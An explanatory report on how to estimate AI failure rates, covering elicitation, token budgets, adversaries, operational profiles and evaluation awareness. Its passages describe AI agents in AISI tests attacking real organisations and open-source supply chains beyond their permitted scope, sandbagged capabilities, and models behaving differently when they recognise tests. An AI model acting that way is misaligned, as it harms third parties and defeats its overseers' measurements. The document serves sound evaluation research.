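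where P(s) is the share of real use that set-up s accounts for. An average cannot be larger than the largest value that goes into it. So if S includes everything that people will actually do with the system, the capability figure is an upper bound on the tendency. This is why developers who want to argue that a model is safe because it *cannot* do something need strong elicitation, meaning a wide S with good prompts, useful tools, many attempts and perhaps further training.

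But no tester can try all of S, so the best result they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) makes this point about prompting, which can miss an ability the model is hiding. More effort brings the lower bound closer to that maximum. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* therefore calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't state how the capability was elicited is a claim about one test configuration.

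Searching for the best set-up can also overstate the success rate. If 20 set-ups all have a true success rate of 10% and each is run 50 times, the best of them will typically show about nine successes, or 18%, by luck alone. Evaluators can correct for this by running the winning set-up again and reporting only the new runs.

Strong elicitation gives the wrong answer for a claim about tendency. If a tester trains a model on harmful responses until it complies with every request, the tester learns what someone with access to the weights could do, but very little about how the deployed system responds when a nurse asks about a dose. Pass rates on capability tests don't settle questions about tendency either. AISI's post on transcripts points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

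How much elicitation effort is enough depends on whose abilities the claim is about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework under which elicitation should reflect the resources available to the people in each threat scenario. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this criterion and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those people would have, such as computing power for further training. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the test was strong enough.

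### How far results move

Elicitation can affect results more than changing the model does. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did.

The best recent evidence concerns token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of difficult tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added earlier AISI data on hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. They allowed budgets from ten to 1,000 times larger than usual and let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback and five more in which the software told it whether each answer was correct. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises how much the budget mattered:

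| Tasks | Change in token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Difficult academic questions | Up to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Short hacking tasks, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million | 80% time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |
| "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack | To at least 30 million | First completed runs |

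The 80% time horizon is defined like METR's 50% horizon, but for a success rate of 80%. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs increase roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a person. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. Newer models also gained more from larger budgets than older models did, so a low budget understates the newest models' capabilities most.

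Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. According to AISI, extra tokens help when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Feedback matters for the same reason, and McFadyen and colleagues found that it helped most where the model could use it to guide further search. An evaluator who tells the model which answers are wrong is therefore simulating an attacker who can find that out.

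In a July 2026 note on metrics, METR wrote that a single score is fine, given a reasonable budget, if scores stay flat as spending rises. If scores keep rising, the metric has to take the spending into account. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks.

Better methods can also raise a result without changing the model or the budget. To study hidden abilities, researchers train "password-locked" models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a certain password. A 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning (further training) could recover the hidden ability but that activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*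 reports a version of steering that did as well as fine-tuning on 11 such models, so the earlier failure was due to the technique used. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore include a date and a list of the methods tried.

A measured rate can be too low or too high for some purpose, depending on which condition changes. In December 2026, AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI describes these results as minimum capabilities because better surrounding software, more money or human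 help could make the models more effective.

Other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, one Windows protection was off, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So 12 out of 12 is a lower bound on what GPT-6.2 Astra could achieve against this network with more elicitation, but not on its success against a company with a competent security team.

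The token budget mattered here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the highest budget in the table above, at least half of the successful runs would have failed, leaving the model with a success rate of 50% or less.

### Attackers who adapt

There is no fixed input distribution for an attacker who adapts each prompt to the system's earlier responses and looks for a new approach when the developer blocks one. If a chatbot always fails on a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary uses, ordinary users will see a failure rate of 0.01%. An attacker who has discovered that kind of prompt can send only those prompts and see a failure rate of 100%. After the developer fixes the fault, the rate for ordinary users falls to zero, but the attacker's rate depends on what other faults they find.

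Broadwater draws a similar line between repeated sampling of fixed prompts, which gives a frequency, and adversarial testing, which looks for the worst case and gives no frequency that can be compared across models. But a tester can get a probability for adversaries by making the attacker part of the repeatable process. The estimand is then

Q(a, k) = the chance that an attacker with access and resources a achieves a given goal within k attempts

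and one trial is a whole campaign by a fresh attacker. The description of a has to say whether the attacker can only send messages or can also fine-tune the model, whether they can see when a classifier has blocked them, how much time and money they have, and what happens when the developer notices them. With a copy of the weights, an attacker can run the model without the company's classifiers, so a rate measured through the company's own service doesn't apply to them at all.

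If the developer bans accounts for detected attacks, a claim about failure probability should state how many accounts the attacker has. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others. With 100 attempts and no bans, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Now suppose the developer bans the account after 10% of failed attempts. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success and a 9.9% chance of a ban, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of success before the account is banned is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. With ten accounts, the attacker's chance of at least one success rises to about 62%, against the same model and safeguards.

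Some evaluators report the effort an attack takes instead of a probability. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way around every system it tested. Q may have fallen a great deal for attacks limited to a minute but hardly changed for a team as skilled as AISI's with a day to work.

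### What AISI's Astra result supports

Tests of capability can also reveal tendencies. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation that AISI ran in July 2026 under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. OpenAI explains that AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

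Dividing the incidents by the 122 runs gives 8.2%, but that isn't the failure rate of any one model, because the runs covered several. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the incidents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Customers could not buy either model in the configuration AISI tested.

On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will use or build on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, and the tests involved no live systems.

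With AISI's tasks and software and without the classifiers, this version of Astra completed an attack outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, several times as often as Sol. The rate can help people decide how much to rely on the classifiers, because it shows what the model may do if they fail. It is not a rate per user or per ordinary task, or the failure rate of the released product, which has safeguards that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

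The surrounding set-up can also affect the measured rate. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI explicitly limited the test to certain local systems. Astra also often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The rate might have been lower if a person had answered "no". The reply made no difference for Sol and GPT-5.5, because they never asked for permission.

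OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour on 54,218 tasks (0.06%) and Sol received 73 (0.13%), according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* by the software security company Socket. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but that this doesn't establish that it will respect its limits everywhere.

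Both results can be right, since the tasks, safeguards and failure events all differ. We can roughly combine them if we assume that a flag and a completed attack are the same kind of failure and that both sets of rates carry over to real use. Under these assumptions, Astra has the lower failure rate if all use resembles OpenAI's coding tasks, but the higher one if tasks like AISI's make up more than about 0.3% of use.

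## Choosing the distribution of inputs

Whether Astra or Sol fails more often depends on how much of their real use resembles each set of tests. This mix of uses is the operational profile, which *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa wanted developers to divide their effort among a product's functions according to how much customers used them.

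Musa later described how this works in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, using an example based on an AT&T service that forwards phone calls. The profile lists every operation, such as processing a fax call, with its probability. The testers allocated 85 of their 500 test cases (17%) to fax calls. Within each operation, however, Musa chose among the kinds of input with equal probability. If there are three kinds of destination for a fax and 90% of real faxes go to the first, two thirds of the fax tests will cover only 10% of fax use.

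The profile also appears in the definition of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the quantity at issue in the licensing of Sizewell B. For a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way, Zhao (2026) defines the PFD in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* as the average failure probability Σ P(x) · p(x), where P(x) is the probability of demand x under the profile and p(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. If testers draw demands at random from the profile, the share of failures estimates the PFD directly. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends this kind of statistical testing.

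Testers who are looking for bugs can reasonably ignore the profile, since strange inputs reveal more of them. But the number of bugs doesn't predict the failure rate well. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

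### Building a profile for an AI system

The first step is to list the kinds of use. Musa's slide *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) starts with who or what initiates an operation: users, external systems, or the system itself. For an AI agent, these could be people typing requests, other programs calling it, and tasks the agent has scheduled for itself. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends dividing use by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the available evidence. Dividing it by country, for example, helps only if failure rates or shares of use differ between countries. The list also needs a category for uses that don't fit any of the others.

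Next, the tester estimates each kind's share of inputs, usually from a usage log, counting inputs in the same unit as the trial. Suppose 60% of prompts are about coding and 5% are medical, but a coding conversation has 40 prompts and a medical one has four. Then 1,000 prompts include 15 coding conversations and 12.5 medical ones, so the two kinds are almost equally common when each trial is a conversation.

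A small log leaves the share of each kind of prompt uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model, which in effect adds a few imaginary entries to the log without deciding what kind they are. If 10 of 200 logged prompts are medical and the tester adds two imaginary entries, the estimated medical share is between 10/202 and 12/202, or 5.0% to 5.9%. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than the imaginary entries do in this example, since a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 2.4% to 9%.

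The third step is to sample real inputs at random within each kind. Finally, the tester measures the failure rate for each kind and weights it by that kind's share of use:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of kind k) × (failure rate of kind k)

Here is the calculation for one model with three different mixes of use:

| Kind of use | Failure rate | Share in deployment | Share in a test with equal thirds | Share if medical use grows |
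|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.1% | 60% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 2% | 5% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Everything else | 0.2% | 35% | 33.3% | 35% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.23%** | **0.77%** | **0.42%** |

The model is the same throughout. In deployment, medical questions make up a twentieth of the traffic but cause 43% of the failures.

A test with equal thirds is still useful if the tester reweights the results. Suppose it has 1,000 prompts of each kind and finds one coding failure, 20 medical failures and two others. Dividing 23 failures by 3,000 prompts gives 0.77%, while weighting the three failure rates by their shares in deployment gives 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% + 0.35 × 0.2% = 0.23%. With these failure rates, the reweighted estimate is slightly more precise than one from 3,000 random prompts, with a standard error of 0.081 percentage points instead of 0.087. A random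 sample would contain only about 150 medical prompts and three medical failures. Testers can also oversample the individual inputs most likely to cause failures and reweight the results, which is called importance sampling.

Reweighting corrects the share of each kind of input, but it does not correct an unrepresentative sample within a kind. Suppose 80% of medical questions are general ones that fail 0.5% of the time, and 20% are about doses and fail 8% of the time. Medical questions as a whole then fail 2% of the time. If half of the medical test prompts are about doses, the measured medical rate is 4.25%, and the overall estimate rises to 0.34% even though the tester used the correct shares for the three main kinds.

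Some shares need to be more accurate than others. Moving one percentage point of traffic from coding to medical questions raises the overall rate by 0.019 points, about a twelfth of the current rate, while moving it from coding to everything else raises the rate by only 0.001 points. It therefore makes sense to focus on estimating the shares of the kinds of input that fail most. If coding makes up the difference, the overall rate would range from 0.18% with a medical share of 2.4% to 0.31% with a share of 9%, the two ends of the interval above.

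A company's average failure rate may describe few of its users. In the example, someone who asks only medical questions has a failure rate 20 times that of someone who only writes code. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues therefore estimate rates at several levels, so that a vendor can look at all use, a programmer at coding, and a Python developer at coding in Python. Each level has its own set of weights. Zhao reports that in their experiments OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of use were like the first set and 10% like the second, the failure rate would be 12.7%. With those shares reversed, it would be 41.2%.

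### A stratified test in practice

Statisticians call the kinds of use strata, and sampling within each of them stratified sampling. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, make this part of a four-step procedure for deciding whether an AI product is good enough to deploy:

1. The company sets a minimum score.
2. Testers and domain experts choose the strata, determine each one's real share, and sample at random within it.
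3. The testers use bootstrapping to estimate uncertainty. They draw 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and see how much the score varies.
4. They calculate a "capability index", which is the distance from the average score down to the minimum, divided by the distance from the average score down to the lower end of the 95% interval. A value below 1 is unacceptable, and a value above 2 is excellent.

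The procedure was tried on two commercial systems. The first estimates the free space on the decks of offshore oil platforms from camera images. It gave an acceptable answer for 35 of 42 images, or 83%, which is above the 70% the company required. The interval ran from 71% to 93%, and the index was 1.12. The errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck.

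The system's success rate in use depends on how common these difficult images are. The paper doesn't report strata or their shares for the 42 test images, only that the experts judged the images representative. Suppose the system fails on every difficult image and on no others, which would make them 17% of the test. In a month when they made up 35% of images, the system would be right 65% of the time and miss the company's target. Bootstrapping can't reveal this risk because it resamples the same 42 images.

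The index also depends on the size of the test. If the system had been right on 350 of 420 images, the success rate would still be 83%, but the index would be about 3.7. The index measures how confident the testers can be that the system exceeds the minimum on inputs like the ones they tested, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a better system.

The second system detects credit card fraud, and the company required it to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%. The data covered over 109 million transactions, about one in 12,000 of them fraudulent. The system missed 0.9% of fraudulent transactions, and 54% of its fraud alarms were false, but it misclassified only about 0.01% of all transactions. These rates differ because each averages over a different group of transactions.

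Albertini and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, two of whom had provided the systems and data. All four found the procedure useful, but two raised objections to the sampling step. One wanted to test a higher share of fraud cases than occurs in reality, because fraud keeps changing. Reweighting allows this. The other pointed out that stratified sampling cannot repair a source dataset that doesn't represent reality, and no calculation on that dataset alone can fix this.

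### Benchmarks as samples

Most benchmarks are not random samples of any traffic. Their makers often pick difficult questions to expose weaknesses or distinguish between models. Zhao considers such benchmarks closer to bug-hunting than to measuring reliability. Some benchmarks try to cover many kinds of task, but covering a task is different from matching how often it occurs in use. A benchmark with ten questions from each of 50 professions gives every profession 2% of the weight, however many of its members use the system.

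Calculating a confidence interval around a benchmark score usually means treating the questions as a sample from a larger population. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues discuss two statistical frameworks that do this, one by Miller at Anthropic and one called HiBayES, and note that both implicitly assume the dataset represents the system's use. Since nobody drew the questions from a list of all possible questions, the population is hypothetical. It is most naturally defined as all the questions the same writers might have produced under the same instructions.

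Consider a benchmark of 400 questions on which a model always fails 40 and never fails the rest. Three claims are possible:

- On these 400 questions, the failure rate is exactly 10%. This claim needs no imaginary population. If the model's answers varied, the only uncertainty would come from that variation, and the tester could reduce it by asking every question many times.
- On questions like these, the failure rate is probably between 7% and 13%. This claim assumes that the 400 questions are independent draws from the imagined population. If ten questions at a time are about the same passage of text, they are not independent, and the interval should probably be wider.
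- On questions from a particular hospital's staff, the failure rate is also around 10%. This claim assumes that the imagined population resembles the hospital's traffic, and the benchmark results contain no evidence about that.

The first claim is often enough. A developer can check whether an update broke anything on a fixed list of questions by comparing the results on that list before and after the update, and a customer whose contract specifies 400 cases that the system must handle can test those cases. The third claim is the one that matters for deployment, and adding benchmark questions from the same writers would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to the hospital.

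### Rewording the same request

Even a detailed profile usually groups many different prompts into one kind of request, but a language model may answer one wording correctly and fail on another. This grouping was less of a problem for older software. For example, a calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25".

The best-known measurements of prompt sensitivity are several years old and come from older models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, so they cannot supply a figure for today's systems. In a study by Sclar and colleagues, cited by Zhao, changing only the format of the prompt changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. The choice of format could also affect which of two models scored higher. A study by Zhou and colleagues, also cited by Zhao, found that models trained to follow instructions were more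 stable across prompts than models without such training, but avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) still lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons testers have trouble generalising from particular tests.

A gap of 76 points is the difference between the best and worst formats, so it isn't a failure rate in use. To get that, the tester needs to know how often people use each wording. Zhao writes K(x | d) for the share of users making request d who word it as x. The overall failure rate is then

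p = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · p(x)

where the first sum runs over requests and the second over the wordings of each request. Suppose 99% of customers word a billing question in ways that fail 0.1% of the time, while 1% paste in a long email thread, and those prompts fail 30% of the time. The failure rate for billing questions is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.40%. A tester who tried only the usual wordings would report 0.1%, and one who reported the worst wording would say 30%.

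A random sample of prompts from a log already contains different wordings in roughly the right proportions, and Zhao warns against counting this variation a second time. Testers who write the prompts themselves are more likely to get the proportions wrong, because they tend to write complete, correctly spelled questions. Asking a model to paraphrase those questions produces more wordings, but it doesn't show how often users write each one. Some paraphrases may also change the meaning of the question, and then a different answer isn't a failure.

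### Official guidance on operating conditions

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, states that performance measured on a dataset is valid for operations only if the dataset represents the defined deployment conditions. It asks for data that is sound (each sample is a legitimate input) and complete (the samples cover all potential inputs). But a dataset with one example of every kind of input would meet both conditions and could still have the wrong proportions, so testers also need to know how often each kind occurs in deployment.

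The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a system's error rate can rise when the proportions of common and rare cases change. Learning methods tend to reduce errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones. If a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients uses an imaging system trained at a university hospital, cases that were rare in training may be common among its patients, raising the error rate.

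The 2025 report suggests listing all the scenarios in which the system will operate and setting a required performance for each. This helps when nobody knows the share of each scenario, because if no scenario has a failure rate above 2%, neither does any mix of them. In the example above, 2% is a valid upper limit for every user and every future mix, as long as the rates within each kind stay the same, but it is a much weaker claim than 0.23%.

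The limit also applies only to scenarios on the list. If 1% of use falls outside the list and the system always fails there, the overall rate in the example rises from 0.23% to about 1.23%. The 2023 report acknowledges that testers can't collect data on scenarios that have not yet occurred, except through simulation. Some systems have detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but the 2025 report notes that testing them requires assuming that known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

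### New products and changing users

A new product has no usage log, so Musa's StickyMinds article suggests using data from an earlier release or a similar system. It also recommends asking the business side of the company, which usually has to estimate how much customers will use each function in order to show that the product will be profitable. Asking the business side suits a call-forwarding service with a fixed set of functions better than a chatbot, which people can ask anything. A coding assistant's business plan may not mention medical questions, but some users will ask them. Traffic from a similar chatbot, or a public collection of conversations, may reveal such uses, although the people in those conversations may differ from the new product's users.

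Musa thought an imperfect profile was far better than none, and this is probably right for deciding what to test. But a failure probability based on a single guessed profile can seem more precise than it is. When the developer can't justify exact shares, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If the developer expects medical questions to be between 2% and 15% of traffic, with coding making up the difference, the failure rate is between 0.17% and 0.42%. The developer can also report the failure rate for each kind of use and let customers apply their own shares.

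Users' behaviour may also depend on the system. Someone who gets a refusal may reword the request, and someone who gets a wrong answer may ask a follow-up question or stop using the system for that purpose. Over time, users may avoid tasks on which the system often fails, which lowers the failure rate without a change to the model. They may also come to trust the system and ask harder questions.

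An update can make a system more reliable on some uses and less reliable on none, yet still raise its overall failure rate by changing what people use it for. Suppose the developer halves the failure rate on medical questions from 2% to 1%. With the original mix of uses, the overall rate falls from 0.24% to 0.19%. But if users notice the improvement and medical questions grow from 5% to 15% of traffic at the expense of coding, the overall rate becomes 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.15 × 1% + 0.35 × 0.2%, or 0.27%.

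A usage log from the old version can't show how people will respond to the new one. The developer could give the new version to a random group of users and compare what they ask with what everyone else asks. But this comparison will show only the early response, because people may need months to learn what they can trust the system to do.

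## Checking that test conditions match deployment

A tester who samples prompts from a perfect usage log still measures only how the system behaves during the test. Write p_test(x) for the failure probability on prompt x under test, and p_use(x) for the failure probability on the same prompt in deployment. With enough trials, the measured rate settles at Σ P(x) · p_test(x), which differs from the deployment rate by

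Σ P(x) · (p_use(x) − p_test(x))

The number of trials doesn't appear in this expression, so a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value without reducing the difference.

An ordinary mismatch, such as a search tool that works differently in the test, can make the failure rate in testing differ from the rate in deployment. Another cause in language models is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises a test or acts as if it did. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts in deployment but never on prompts it recognises as tests, and it recognises 99% of test prompts. A test with a million prompts will produce about 100 failures. The tester will report a failure rate of 0.01%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.008% to 0.012%, but the true deployment rate will be 100 times the reported rate.

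A test can also overestimate the failure probability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

A claim that failures are rare can be wrong if the model recognises even a few test prompts as tests. If it recognises 5% of them and behaves differently on those, the test provides no evidence about how it handles such prompts in use. In the worst case it fails on all of them, which adds five percentage points to the failure rate. That is unlikely, but failing on more than one in 500 of them would be enough to push the overall rate above one in 10,000, so anyone claiming that rate has to rule this out.

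### Being able to tell, saying so and acting on it

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in different ways, and the results often disagree. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates prompted awareness (whether a model can distinguish tests from real use when asked) from unprompted awareness (whether it mentions a test in its reasoning or output). Neither measure shows whether awareness changes the model's behavior.

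In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. According to Li and colleagues, nine frontier models of the time classified 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The usual score for this task is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents.

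Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the likely motivation was to measure a model's performance. When asked instead where the same transcripts came from, it called them tests more than 89% of the time. Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognize tests when asked as an upper bound on its ability to do so unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to notice a test on its own. The bound assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

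Models often detect a test without mentioning it in their responses. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three responses to each. For every model, at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of test awareness. Yet the models' internal signals distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. Prompts with the most test-like internal signals were hardly more likely than others to produce a comment about testing.

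Counting a model's comments about being tested gives at best a lower limit on its awareness of tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview acted as if it knew about a test without any trace of this in its written reasoning. Frequent comments are still a warning. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

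*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The kind that matters for estimating a failure probability is acting on the awareness, because a model that recognises every test but behaves as it would in deployment doesn't bias the estimate.

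### Changing awareness and measuring behaviour

Researchers can test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour by changing that awareness and rerunning the same prompts. The simplest way is to tell the model whether it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to reveal unspoken awareness through a marker in its output. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, while telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model already in deployment.

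A model may not believe what the tester tells it, so other researchers steer its internal signals. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more.

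Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. It found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Another possible explanation it gives is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. In that case, the model would also do this with real attackers, and the original test results would be roughly accurate.

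Steering also has side effects that make the second explanation hard to rule out. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds that in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, some of the same neurons support both refusing requests and talking about being tested. Suppressing them lowered the refusal rate. When the researchers left the refusal-related part intact, the refusal rate partly recovered, although the model still talked less about testing. Some of the apparent effect of awareness was therefore probably direct damage to refusal.

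A test's perceived purpose can also affect the failure rate. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examines the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B on potentially dangerous requests. When its reasoning treated a request as the user's test of its ability to follow instructions, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning treated the request as the user's test of its limits. Suppressing both interpretations at once could raise or lower the failure rate, depending on which is more common.

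If a model fails on 1% of prompts in a test and 3% after steering, the increase is a reason to doubt the 1% figure. The tester can't simply report 3% as the deployment rate instead, and needs a more realistic test to estimate it.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that a model's awareness of being tested in agent scenarios depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is, so adding detail does not necessarily help. In its case study, AISI ran tasks from real deployments inside its evaluation software, which helps separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. Claude Opus 4.8 talked about being tested more than other recent models did. For this model, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic relied partly on a pilot with its own staff and on test environments that it believed the model could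 not tell from real use.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make test inputs realistic is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete everything after it.
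2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a written instruction for a grading model for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of simulated responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

One trial is one response. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and around 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour it tracked, 11 concern content, such as hate or encouraging a harmful dependence on the model, and 9 concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool results.

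The forecasts cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues included only conversations with the "Thinking" versions of the models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employees' conversations, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programs that call the model through the API, and the coding agent Codex (except in a separate experiment). A hospital that uses a model through the API therefore can't take the model's failure rate from this study.

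The method also replaces only one response per conversation, so the earlier answers all come from the old model. In real use, the new model's first answer affects what the user writes next, and its early mistakes stay in the conversation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but the method could still miss a failure that builds up over a long exchange with the new model.

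### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler baselines. The "Challenging Prompts" baseline uses real prompts that had caused misbehaviour and covers nine of the content categories. The other assumes that the new model will fail as often as its predecessor.

When a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts baseline. Three of the baseline's six misses were in the extremism category, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the prompts, so the baseline predicted no change.

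A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes in these categories, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%). Press coverage sometimes dropped the restriction to large changes. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time.

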